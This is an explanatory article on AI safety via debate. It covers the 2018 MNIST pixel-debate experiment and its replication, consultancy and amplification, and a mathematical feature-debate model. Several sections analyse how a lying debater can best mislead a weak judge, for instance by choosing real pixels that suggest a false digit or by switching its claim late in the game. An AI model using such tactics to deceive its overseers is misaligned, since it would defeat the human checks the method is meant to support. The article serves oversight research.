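# Debate over a few pixels: checking what an image shows piece by piece

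## The problem: judging an image one cannot see

A pixel debate is a game in which two agents argue for different answers about an image. The agents see the whole image, but the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal. *AI safety via debate* (OpenAI, 2018), a public introduction to the idea, gives the example of a handwritten 5. Bob argues that the digit is a 5, and Alice argues that it is a 6. They take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has six. Alice picks pixels along the bottom curve, which could just as well belong to a 6. Bob picks pixels at the top right, where most 6s are empty. The judge decides from these six pixels that the digit is a 5.

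An ordinary image classifier can read a digit almost perfectly when it can see the picture, so the game isn't needed for that. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the research paper behind the introduction, presents a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check unaided. People can train a system by showing it how to do a task, for instance by labelling photographs. When they cannot do the task, they can often still judge the result. Few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. Both methods fail when the result is too complicated to judge. The paper proposes having a second system attack the first one's answer while a person listens, and the hidden digit is a small model of that situation.

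### Debate, and why the picture is hidden

Debate here means a zero-sum game (one side's gain is the other's loss) in which two agents argue for competing answers before a judge who knows less or can do less than they can. The judge, a person or model, decides the debate from what the agents say or reveal. In the basic version, both agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge names a winner.

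Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one line of argument, but if both debaters always choose their best reply, the way it ends is evidence about all the lines they did not take. After training, the agent answers without a debate, and the hope is that the debates have made honest answers its best policy. The method depends on what they call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they leave this for experiments to settle case by case.

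Such experiments were hard to run in 2018 because AI systems were mostly weaker than people, so nobody could have a person judge agents that reasoned better than they did. The paper therefore gives the agents extra information instead of extra intelligence, or in its words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". OpenAI describes the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale, and each pixel as a stand-in for one point in a discussion. Occasionally an image really is too large for a judge to look at in full. One of the paper's examples is the question of whether a ten-gigapixel image of the sky supports cosmic inflation, where the agents would have to point the judge to parts of the image.

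A judge who lacks information usually has a different problem from one who cannot follow an argument. The first would know the answer at once if shown the whole image, while the second gains nothing from seeing more of the argument. The 2018 pixel game raised a weak classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which is evidence about judges who lack information. Whether the result carries over to judges who cannot follow the argument is a separate question.

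The experiments also simplify the debate by fixing each agent's role. In the proposal, both agents may pick any answer, including the same one, and neither has to lie. In the experiments, an honest player argues for the true label, and a liar earns a reward when the judge picks a false one. The reasoning is that if the honest player can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and an agent that learns to play well will end up honest.

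### Consultancy and amplification

If the judge does better with the debaters' six pixels than with six random ones, the arguing may not be the reason. A single agent who could see the picture might have chosen pixels that helped just as much. Consultancy tests this by having one agent pick an answer and the evidence for it, with no opponent. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an August 2026 forum post that re-runs the pixel game, the consultant commits to whichever combination of label and revealed patches scores highest with the judge, whether or not the label is correct. The 2018 experiment had no consultant and compared debate only with random pixels.

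Researchers who study debates in words use "consultancy" a little differently. In *inference only debate experiments using math problems*, for example, the consultant must argue for a randomly assigned answer, which may be wrong. Whether adding an opponent helps depends on the judge and the task. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics, provided that the judge was above a certain level of capability. In other tests, on coding and reasoning tasks where the debaters chose their own positions, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions.

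Amplification has the same aim as debate but doesn't involve opponents arguing. It splits a hard question into subquestions, answers those, and combines the answers. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) have a person split the question and combine the answers, while copies of the AI system answer the subquestions. The system then learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it can help more with the next, harder question. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person splits that job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact, and the splitting continues down to questions such as whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The method requires people who can split a task and do its smallest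 pieces.

Amplification can also deal with material that is too large for a person to take in. The person looks at small parts as needed, and the questions get smaller until each depends on isolated facts, much like the task of a judge who sees six pixels. According to Christiano and colleagues, the largest conceptual difference from debate is that an independent copy of the system answers the subquestions, rather than a debater with a position to defend. They tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the person. They acknowledge that these trials do not show whether people can break down interesting real-world tasks.

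Debate has an advantage over amplification that matters a lot for images. In amplification, someone has to think of the right subquestion, and there may be far too many candidates. In debate, a debater who wants to win will look for it. When only six of an image's 784 pixels can be revealed, most of the work is finding the informative ones.

### Why perception is a hard case

Both methods must end at a piece small enough for the judge to settle outright. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares splitting a task into manageable subtasks to the way a debate eventually closes in on a claim that is easy to verify. Long multiplication is easy to split up, since anyone who can do it can also write out the steps. But people recognize a scrawled 5 or a cat without steps they could write out, and if asked for reasons, they tend to name a few features that would fit many other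 things too.

Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, built a theory of knowledge on the observation that we can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot tell how we do it. He also held that attending wholly to one detail destroys its meaning, because the meaning lay in what the detail contributed to the whole. A single pixel is an extreme case, because it has a brightness and a position but nothing about it resembles the digit 5.

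Some experimental evidence supports the gap between recognising and telling. Wong, Wadee and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil's in the g-Tails*, tested skilled readers on the "looptail" g, the printed lowercase form with a closed loop below the line, which readers see constantly. Only one of the 38 participants could write it correctly, according to a passage of the study quoted by ScienceAlert, and nearly half showed no knowledge that the form existed. According to Time, the researchers' explanation is that people who never write a letter learn only the features that distinguish it from other letters.

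That explanation cuts both ways for pixel debate. It suggests that readers could not supply a full list of reasons even if a debater demanded one. But if recognition runs on a small number of distinguishing features, then a few well-placed pixels may carry most of what a judge needs, as Bob's did at the top right of the 5. (The study concerned what people remember of a letter's shape, which is not quite the same as how they recognise it.)

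*Intuition*, an essay in a sequence on whether thinking can be broken into parts, argues that nearly all thinking has this difficulty. The brain delivers results and hides the computation, whether the result is a caught ball or a product from the times tables. Debate therefore always contains a step that nobody can split, which is judging the final statement. In a dispute about a holiday, that step can be as small as knowing how long it takes to get a passport, but with six dots on a blank field, it is seeing a 5 in them, which is the original problem with most of the picture missing.

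Irving and colleagues raise a related worry about debate in general. Many judgments combine several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. They think this is manageable when the evidence combines by something as simple as addition, since a debater can state a total and the opponent can challenge any part of it. They are not sure debate works when the evidence combines in a more complicated way. Recognising a shape seems to be such a case, because the significance of one stroke depends on where the other strokes are.

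### The complexity analogy

The reason to expect much from a weak judge comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If a single agent gives this judge a certificate x to check, the judge can settle the questions in the class NP. These have the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there is some x that the judge accepts. If an opponent can respond, the judge must still accept x after every possible reply y, so the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which is one level harder. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, two debaters who play perfectly can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with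 a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit.

The result assumes agents with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who carries out H without error. It also lets the theorist pick a different H for each problem, whereas a human judge or a trained classifier is fixed. The paper calls these arguments "analogies only". *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* adds that the theory requires a judge who has no biases to exploit and who understands that an adversary helped to choose the evidence. A classifier trained only on random pixels meets neither requirement. The complexity classes also describe how difficulty grows with the size of the question, but a six-move game on a picture of fixed size does not grow. At most, the analogy gives a reason to suspect that an opponent adds something a lone agent cannot.

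### Reveals that cannot lie

A reveal shows the judge the true value of a pixel or patch. Debaters choose which one to show but cannot falsify it. Irving and colleagues consider this necessary for debate to work, and they give the example of a coin toss. If nobody ever shows the coin, two agents can argue over heads or tails indefinitely and the judge will learn nothing. The same rule applies in the game where people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The players may say anything, but each may uncover only one pixel, which must be genuine.

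Under this rule, the liar can mislead only by choosing which pixels to show. Alice's points on the lower curve were all real points of a real 5, but together they suggested a 6. OpenAI hopes that such selection favours the truth, on the intuition that an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show what it is than pixels that convincingly show what it is not. That depends on the images and on what convinces the judge, so it needs testing. The pixel game is also a favourable setting for debate, because its rules guarantee that every pixel shown is real and the judge doesn't need to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda that discusses the proposal, asks whether lying stays harder than telling the truth outside domains where statements are easy to fact-check.

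Three public image collections supply most of the pictures for the machine experiments:

- MNIST, from LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each centred in a grey-level field of 28 by 28 pixels.
- Fashion-MNIST has 70,000 images of clothes, shoes and bags in the same format and again in ten classes; Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, designed it as a harder replacement, and the best classifier in their comparison scored 89.7% on it against 97.3% on the digits.
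- CIFAR-10, from Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cat and dog.

### Dividing the judgment or selecting the evidence

Irving and colleagues give an example of a debate that does divide a question. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below some enormous bound. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total for any range is wrong, her figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some addition and subtraction and this one small test.

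Bob's pixels at the top right of the 5 partly work as an argument: a 6 has nothing there, this digit has something there, so it is not a 6. But nobody stated the premise about 6s, which holds only for most of them, and neither debater can show the judge that it is true. The judge has to know it from earlier experience of 6s. The classifier in the 2018 experiment also takes in all the revealed pixels together and produces a score for each digit, as a classifier does with any picture, rather than weighing Bob's point against Alice's one at a time. On this view, the debaters have selected six pixels that suit the judge, and the judge still has to recognize the digit.

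High accuracy alone doesn't show whether debate over a few pixels divides the judgment into parts or only selects the evidence the judge sees. If it divides the judgment, a weak judge might be able to oversee perception it could never manage alone, as long as each part stays small. If it only selects evidence, the judge is limited by its own ability to recognise things, and an opponent helps only to the extent that it leads to a better selection than a single agent would make.

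## The MNIST debate of 2018 and its replication

Irving and colleagues built the judge before the players. The judge is a small convolutional network, the usual kind of neural network for images, which slides filters across a picture to detect local patterns. They took the design from a public tutorial for the TensorFlow software library and changed only the input.

An ordinary digit classifier receives one 28 by 28 grid of brightness values. This judge receives two grids of that size. The mask plane has a 1 at every position the judge may see and a 0 everywhere else. The value plane has the brightness of each visible pixel and a 0 everywhere else. From these two grids, the network computes ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. The digit with the highest logit is the judge's guess.

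The judge was trained on MNIST images with all but six pixels hidden, each labelled with the correct digit. The six pixels were picked at random from those that are not black, and redrawn each time an image appeared. Training ran for 30,000 batches of 128 images, or 64 appearances per training image. A second judge, for games with four pixels, trained for 50,000 batches. On test images with random pixels, the six-pixel judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. These rates are high for so few pixels partly because the revealed pixels are never empty background.

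After that the judge is frozen and does not learn from the games. Irving and colleagues could have kept training it on the pixels that the players reveal, which would have taught it how an adversary picks evidence. They chose not to because this training requires the correct label for every game, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has the correct label. As a result, the judge treats six carefully chosen pixels as if they were random. In 2026, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* re-ran the experiment and instead trained its judges on the pixels revealed in the games.

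### One game, step by step

A six-pixel game goes as follows:

1. Both players see a digit from the MNIST test set. The honest player claims the true digit and the liar claims a false one. Neither can change its claim later, which is the rule of precommitment.
2. The first player reveals a non-black pixel, the second player reveals another, and they alternate until each has revealed three.
3. The judge computes its ten logits from the six pixels. It has no information about what either player claimed.
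4. The program compares the logits of the two claimed digits and ignores the other eight. The higher one wins.

In the game where Alice tries to pass off a 5 as a 6, only the judge's logits for 5 and 6 count once both players have made their claims. Alice's three pixels on the bottom curve don't refute Bob's claim, since a 5 has a bottom curve too. Bob's three pixels at the top right fit a 5 much better than they fit most 6s, so the logit for 5 is higher and Bob wins.

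The same six points would also fit an 8, which has ink in both places. If the judge had scored 8 highest of all ten digits, Bob would still have won, because Alice had committed to 6. A win for the honest player therefore shows only that the judge scored the true digit higher than one particular false one, not that it would have picked the true digit out of all ten.

Irving and colleagues also ran the game without precommitment. In that version the judge's top choice among all ten digits decides the game, and any wrong digit counts as a win for the liar. The liar can start by hinting at a 6 and finish by making the picture look like an 8.

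### How the players choose their pixels

Both players use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that many game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, and neither is a trained network. Each rollout, or trial, starts from the current position and adds pixels in turn until the budget is full. The program then runs the judge on the finished set and uses the outcome to update its record of every move in that rollout. After 10,000 rollouts, the player makes the move that the search visited most often, and the other player runs its own search.

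The search has to balance moves that have done well against moves it has barely tried. For the second part, each move a in a position s gets a bonus:

U(s, a) = c · P · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here N(s, a) is the number of rollouts that have tried the move, and the sum under the root counts the tries of all moves from that position. The constant c is 1. P is 1 divided by the number of non-black pixels, so every pixel starts out equal. The more often the search tries a move, the smaller its bonus. The rule comes from AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level. Its search adds this bonus to the move's average result so far. AlphaGo Zero also had a neural network that set P higher for promising moves before the search had tried them. The pixel players have no such network and must find good pixels by trying them.

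A digit with 150 lit pixels has about 14 billion different sets of six, so the players cannot try them all, and 10,000 rollouts cover very few of them. The last move is much easier because only 145 pixels remain and the player can test each one many times. The players therefore come close to perfect play at the end of a game but play less reliably at the start, which matters for the question of who should move first.

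Because the players have full access to the judge, they can check how it will react to any set of pixels from the image they are debating. A trained player would have to predict this from experience with other images and would sometimes be wrong. Irving and colleagues describe their setup as the limit of debate agents that make no such errors. Their result therefore concerns the game and the judge, and does not show whether agents could learn to play the game well.

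The same access also makes both players very good at persuading this particular judge. A few months later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* listed as an open question whether people can judge a debate accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. The pixel game has a small version of that imbalance, since the liar can test thousands of possible deceptions before each move. But the honest player can test just as many replies, and both players can only point at real pixels.

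### Nine lies for every image

When the liar must commit to one false digit, its chances of winning depend on which digit it picks. To cover every possibility, Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them.

This favours the liar, and so does noise in the search. If the honest player had a 1% chance of losing any one game through an unlucky search, it would lose at least one of the nine games about 9% of the time. To limit the effect, they played each lie three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The averaging raised the honest player's win rate only slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

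### The results

The random-pixel column shows how often the judge names the right digit without any players. The last two columns show how often the honest player wins.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest player | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | average | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
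| 6 | honest player | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | average | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The honest player beats the random-pixel baseline in every row, even though the liar picks half of the evidence. As Irving and colleagues hoped, three well-chosen pixels from the honest player seem to help the judge more than the liar's three pixels mislead it.

The best-known figures from the experiment are the rises in the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. These rises compare different decisions, because the judge must rank the true digit first out of ten when it sees random pixels, but only above one named rival in games with precommitment. Only the games without precommitment use the same ten-way decision as the random-pixel baseline, and in those games accuracy rises from 59.4% to 74.4% with six pixels and from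 48.2% to 59.7% with four.

The gain is 15 points instead of 29.5 with six pixels, and 11.5 instead of 37 with four, so precommitment accounts for about half of the well-known gain with six pixels and more than two thirds with four. On the ten-way decision, the judge was about as accurate with four debated pixels (59.7%) as with six random ones (59.4%). When the honest player also had to move first, the judge's accuracy with four debated pixels was 51.0%, less than three points better than with random pixels.

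Precommitment helps the honest player because it can choose different pixels in each game. It can show the top right against the claim that the digit is a 6, and something else against the claim that it is a 9. Without precommitment, its three pixels have to work against all nine rivals at once. The honest player must still beat all nine rivals in the precommitted game, and this is not in itself an easier test, because on one fixed set of pixels, a digit that outscores each of the other nine also ranks first out of ten.

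### Why committing to a lie hurts the liar

Precommitment prevents the liar from changing the lie during the game. It doesn't limit the initial choice of lie, since the nine games already give the liar the best one. Suppose Alice could leave her claim open in the game about the 5. Bob's pixels at the top right rule out most 6s, but 8s and 9s have ink there. Alice could drop the 6, choose her remaining pixels to fit an 8, and use Bob's own evidence to support it. Bob would have to guard against this from his first move.

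Irving and colleagues see this as an example of a more general reason debates can be short. In their holiday example, Alice should lose if she drops Alaska partway through and proposes Hawaii instead. When a debater can't switch answers, the opponent has much less to cover, and the judge needs to hear only the evidence that bears on one dispute.

Precommitment also comes closer than anything else in the experiment to dividing a perceptual judgment into parts. It replaces "which digit is this?" with "is this a 5 or a 6?", and nine such two-way questions would be enough to answer the first. The judge still has to answer each one by looking at six pixels and deciding which digit they resemble more. The judge is never asked a smaller question, such as whether a certain stroke is present or whether two strokes meet. Precommitment helps by narrowing the choice of answers, but leaves the recognition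 itself undivided.

### The second player's advantage

In every pair of rows, the honest player wins more often when the liar goes first. Under perfect play, moving second is never a disadvantage. If the first player had a strategy that wins against anything, the second player could use it too by ignoring the opponent's latest move on each turn. The judge would then see six pixels that could also have come from a game in which the second player went first and followed that strategy. The order of the reveals makes no difference to the judge, so the second player would win.

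If the stolen strategy calls for a pixel that the opponent has just revealed, the second player reveals any other pixel and treats it as the opponent's move. The strategy still wins because it beats every possible move by the opponent.

The argument does not show how large the advantage is. In the 2018 results it is about 3 points with precommitment, but without precommitment it is 14 points with six pixels and 17 with four. The larger advantage without precommitment fits the explanation of how the liar adapts. A liar who has not committed to a digit and moves last can choose a pixel that favours whichever digit is then closest to winning, and the honest player has no move left to respond with.

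For debates in general, Irving and colleagues suggest several ways to remove this kind of advantage. The players could move simultaneously or play two games with the order reversed. The judge could also give one side a head start, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. They note that a head start requires smooth scores from the judge, which people may find hard to supply. A pixel judge already produces such scores, so they could have added a fixed amount to the first player's logit, but they didn't try this and reported the average over both orders.

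### Why the best lies were 8 and 9

The liar's wins in the precommitted game cluster on two digits, while the six-pixel judge's mistakes on random pixels have no clear pattern. A 5 is particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9.

In both lies, the false digit has more ink than the true one. An 8 has strokes in most of the places where a 5 does, plus some others, and many 9s look like a 4 with the top closed. To refute such a lie, the honest player would want to point to a gap, such as the open side of the 5 where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allow only non-black pixels. The honest player can only point to ink that the false digit lacks, as Bob did against the 6.

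A lie in the other direction is easier to refute. If the liar claims that an 8 is a 5, the honest player can reveal part of the stroke that a 5 doesn't have. So the liar does best by claiming a digit that contains most of the true one. Since the judge is not especially likely to answer 8 or 9 when the pixels are random, the pattern must come from how the players choose pixels under this rule.

Irving and colleagues suggest this explanation and think that showing black pixels would make it easier to prove that a digit is not an 8, but they did not test this. It might help less than it seems to, because handwriting varies. A single black pixel is strong evidence against an 8 only if nearly every 8 has ink at that spot, and many black pixels in a real 8 lie just beside a stroke. The judge would need to have learned how much a black pixel at each position matters.

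The restriction matters beyond MNIST because people often recognise something by noticing that a part is missing, and a game about evidence has to let the players show that. In this game, the honest player lost to the liar on about one image in nine. An unknown share of those losses came from the restriction, which kept the honest player from making its best argument.

### No single agent to compare with

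Without a consultant for comparison, the results can't show that the contest caused the gain. Researchers can make that comparison in several ways, which test different things. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study of text debates, uses three of them.

- Single consultancy is the usual one-agent version, with an assigned answer that is correct half of the time.
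- Ensembled consultancy runs two such sessions, one for each answer, and averages the judge's results. This corrects for a judge who tends to give scores that are too high or too low.
- Double consultancy puts both sets of speeches in front of the judge at once, but neither speaker can reply to the other.

Debate differs from double consultancy only in that the speakers can respond to each other, so the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two measures how much refutation contributes. In the pixel game's version of double consultancy, the honest player and the liar would each pick three pixels without seeing the other's choices. If the judge were then as accurate as in a debate, the benefit would come from having two advocates rather than from their exchange. If the judge were also as accurate when a single agent named a digit and picked all six pixels, the second advocate would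 be unnecessary.

The second player's advantage in the 2018 results is one indirect hint that responding matters. The second player can react to everything, and it does better than the first, especially without precommitment. But a weak search could produce the same gap, because the second player also makes the last move, which is the easiest to calculate.

The 2026 re-run added the single-agent comparison missing from the 2018 experiment. According to *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, debate with a frozen judge barely beat averaging the judge's own predictions over random masks, and debate with trained judges did about as well as consultancy. The 2018 figures are still good evidence that chosen pixels can help a weak judge and that the honest player usually wins this game, but they are weak evidence that the benefit comes from having an opponent.

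### The 2019 replication

In 2019 Kovařík, Gajdova, Lindner, Finnveden and Agrawal rebuilt the game at the third AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams carry out research projects. Irving advised them. They kept the frozen judge, the non-black pixels and the two versions of the liar, with and without precommitment. They varied the length of the game and the strength of the players, which the original had mostly held fixed. Games had budgets of 4, 6 or 10 pixels, and players used either no rollouts (random moves) or 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 rollouts for each decision.

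The replication's win rates were close to those of 2018. The honest player won more often when the judge saw more pixels. The team used a standard version of Monte Carlo tree search instead of the one with the AlphaGo Zero bonus, so the original result doesn't seem to depend on which version is used.

Going second was a large advantage for weak players, those with few rollouts, but most of the advantage disappeared as the number of rollouts grew. The team concluded that the second player's ability to react to the first is not decisive in this game. They conjectured that the advantage arises because the search finds it easier to look fewer moves ahead. With few rollouts, the first player can't foresee the replies to its pixels, which isn't a problem for the player who moves last because no reply follows.

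If that is right, the second player's advantage mostly comes from imperfect play and is a weaker hint that responding matters. The strategy-stealing argument is compatible with this, since it allows the advantage to be zero. The 2018 results fit this explanation less well, because players with 10,000 rollouts still had gaps of 14 and 17 points without precommitment. Perhaps those players were not yet strong enough for the gap to close.

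The replication can't settle this because it tested stronger players on fewer images. The team used 10,000 images for random players and 4,000 for players with 100 rollouts, but only 400 for players with 1,000 rollouts and 100 each for players with 10,000 and 100,000. With 100 images, a win rate near 87% has a margin of error of almost seven points either way. The original experiment used all 10,000 test images for its players, which gives a margin of well under one point. In some of the replication's tests, players with 100,000 rollouts did slightly worse than players with 10,000, and the team thought the small samples might be the reason.

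The team also ran the game on Fashion-MNIST, where the honest player's win rates were somewhat lower in all scenarios. They attribute this to clothes filling more of the frame than pen strokes do, which gives the players many more pixels to choose from on every turn and makes the search harder. The classes are also harder to tell apart, even with the whole picture in view. If the search is the problem, more rollouts should close the gap with the digits. But if a few pixels of a shirt look too much like a few pixels of a coat for the judge to tell them apart, better players will not help much.

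Kovařík and his colleagues were careful about what a win rate means, because agents in the debate proposal choose their own answers, and what matters is which they would choose if both played well. Finding out would require running a debate between every pair of answers and tabulating the results. Choosing an answer then becomes a move in a second game. That game is in equilibrium when neither agent could do better by changing only its own way of choosing. The team defined the truth-promotion likelihood as the probability that an agent picks the true answer in such an equilibrium.

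A made-up case shows how this can differ from the win rate. Suppose the image is a 4, and 4 beats every other digit in a debate except 9. If 9 also beats everything else, agents will wrongly claim 9, even though 4 wins eight of its nine debates. Now suppose 9 loses to 7 instead. Then 4 beats 7, 7 beats 9 and 9 beats 4, as in rock, paper, scissors. If each of these three also beats all the remaining digits, the agents should claim each of the three a third of the time.

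The 2018 experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it never included a debate between two false digits. For each image, it covered only nine of the 45 possible pairings between ten digits. The Safety Camp team lacked the computing power to measure the truth-promotion likelihood and left it for later. Its results, like the original ones, therefore show how often the true digit beats every false one, but not which answer the agents would give on images where it loses to at least one.

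### Training a classifier on debate outcomes

In the original experiment, the players only defended digits assigned to them, and no system learned from the debates. The Safety Camp team added a simple version of the missing step, using debates to train a neural network to give answers. The network sees the whole image and predicts a digit, which two players with 100 rollouts per move then debate before the six-pixel judge. One player defends the predicted digit, and the other may argue for anything without committing to a digit beforehand. The program adjusts the network to make that prediction more likely if the defender wins and leaves it unchanged if the defender loses.

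Training was stable, and the network ended up considerably more accurate than the debates that had trained it. The likely explanation, which the team also gave, is that some of the errors cancel out. Suppose debates about images of a 5 usually end in the answer 5 and occasionally in 3, 6 or 8. The network sees thousands of these images in full, most of them labelled 5, so it can learn what they have in common and will not reproduce the occasional errors. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If debates nearly always end in the answer 9 for a certain style of 4, the network will learn to classify that style as a 9.

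It is the first result in this line of work in which debates produce a system that answers without a debate, as planned in the 2018 proposal. But the network still depended on the correct labels indirectly, because it learned about digits from a judge that had been trained on those labels before the games began. In the situations debate is meant for, someone would first have to find a judge who is competent on small pieces of evidence, without having an answer key for the whole question.

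The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of arguing. With 100 rollouts, the players were weak, and the team acknowledged that debates at this level train a network about as well as debates with random moves would. They expected stronger players to give clearly better results but lacked the resources to run them. A network that sees the whole image might have done nearly as well by learning from the judge's guesses on random pixels, without any players.

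## A mathematical model of revealing features

The 2018 experiment and its replication measured how often the honest player wins one particular game, but they can't show which kinds of question such a game can settle. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Ryan Carey turn the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate and prove when its outcome must be true.

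In this model, a world is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, written w = (w₁, w₂, …). For a picture, each number could be the brightness of one pixel. A question is a function f that turns the list into an answer between 0 and 1. The answer can be a quantity, such as the share of the picture that is bright, or the truth value of a claim, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

The game has four steps:

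1. Both debaters see the whole world and state their answers, a₁ and a₂, at the same time.
2. A coin toss decides who goes first. The debaters then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N of them, with no repeats.
3. The judge forms a belief f̂, which is the average of f over all worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by how probable each world is. Statisticians call this the posterior mean.
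4. Each debater's reward is the opponent's distance from f̂ minus its own. For the first debater, that is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

If the judge ends at 0.6 and the answers were 0.7 and 0.2, the distances are 0.1 and 0.4. The debater who answered 0.7 gains 0.3 and the other loses 0.3.

The model leaves out false reveals. Kovařík and Carey reason that if the judge can check a single feature per debate, an opponent will point to any false one, so a debater gains nothing by lying about a feature.

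The judge in this model starts with the correct probability of every possible world and updates correctly on the features it sees, but it treats those features as if nobody had chosen them. The judge in the MNIST game, which was trained on random pixels, makes the same mistake, and its probabilities are only approximate.

A debate is truth-promoting in a given world if debaters who play optimally always produce the true answer. It is ε-truth-promoting if optimal play never produces an answer more than ε away from the truth. The truth-promotion likelihood in the 2019 replication was a different measure, the probability of getting exactly the right answer.

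### Which answers are optimal

Once both answers are in, the debater with the higher answer wants the judge's belief to be as high as possible, and the other wants it as low as possible. Where the belief ends up under perfect play depends on who goes first:

low = max over i₁, min over i₂, …, max over i₂ₙ₋₁, min over i₂ₙ of f̂

high = min over i₁, max over i₂, …, min over i₂ₙ₋₁, max over i₂ₙ of f̂

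Here i₁, i₂ and so on are the features in the order the debaters reveal them, and the n in the subscripts is the number of features each debater reveals. The low value is the result when the debater who wants a high belief goes first, and the high value is the result when that debater goes second.

The low value can never exceed the high one, because a debater who goes second can fit each reply to the opponent's last reveal. As in the pixel game, going second either helps or makes no difference.

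Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between the low and high values. The coin toss makes both orders equally likely, so the belief ends at the low value half the time and at the high value the other half. Every answer between the two has the same average distance from the final belief. An answer outside the range has a greater average distance, so it earns the debater less reward.

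The debate's worst error is therefore the distance from the truth to the farther end of the range. If the range runs from 0.3 to 0.6 and the truth is 0.5, the debate can be wrong by up to 0.2.

A debate is probably unreliable if its result depends heavily on the order of play. When the debaters give different answers from within the range, the one who argues second wins by exactly the difference between the answers. A large advantage from going second therefore means the range is wide, and the worst error is at least half the range's width. In the 2018 experiment, the order mattered far more without precommitment than with it, so by this test the games without precommitment look much less trustworthy.

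The test can't certify that a debate is reliable, however. The range can shrink to a single point that is far from the truth.

### Enough reveals, and one too few

If f depends on at most N features, feature debate is truth-promoting. Either debater can reveal every relevant feature, whatever the opponent does, after which the judge's belief equals the true answer. The low and high values therefore both equal the true answer, so no other answer is optimal.

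The guarantee can fail completely when f depends on one more feature than each side can reveal. Suppose each side has two reveals and the question is whether three particular features all equal exactly 1, which they do. The judge treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so it assigns probability zero to a feature being exactly 1. After the honest player reveals two of the features, the judge still assigns probability zero to the third being 1. The liar uses both reveals on irrelevant features, so the judge's belief that all three equal 1 stays at 0 and the error is 1, the largest possible.

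That world is extremely unlikely by the judge's own estimate. But Kovařík and Carey also show that for some questions on N + 1 features, the average error over all worlds is one half. Debate can still give the right answer to some questions with too many relevant features. The identity of a digit depends on far more than three pixels, and the honest player still usually won the precommitted games with three reveals per side.

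### Three questions about a hundred pixels

How badly a short debate fails depends on the question. Suppose a picture has 100 pixels, each bright or dark. The judge thinks each pixel is equally likely to be either, independently of the others. Each debater can reveal two pixels.

Suppose 70 of a picture's 100 pixels are bright, and the question is what share is bright. The debater with the higher answer reveals two bright pixels, and the other reveals two dark ones. The judge expects half of the remaining 96 to be bright, so its belief is (2 + 48)/100 = 0.50. The order of play makes no difference, and 0.50 is the only optimal answer. A debater who truthfully answers 0.70 loses 0.20 to an opponent who answers 0.50.

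The opponent's choice of pixels contributes little to this error. Even four bright pixels would raise the belief only to 0.52, because they give the judge no information about the other 96. The picture is also unusual for this judge, which expects only about one picture in 25,000 to have 70 or more bright pixels. An answer of 0.50 is wrong by only about 4 percentage points on average across the pictures the judge expects.

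If the question is whether the number of bright pixels is odd, the judge's belief stays at one half until it has seen all 100 pixels, because any hidden pixel is as likely to flip the answer as to leave it unchanged. The only optimal answer is therefore one half, which is wrong by 0.5 on every picture, including the most ordinary ones. The judge has learned nothing, but it hasn't been misled either.

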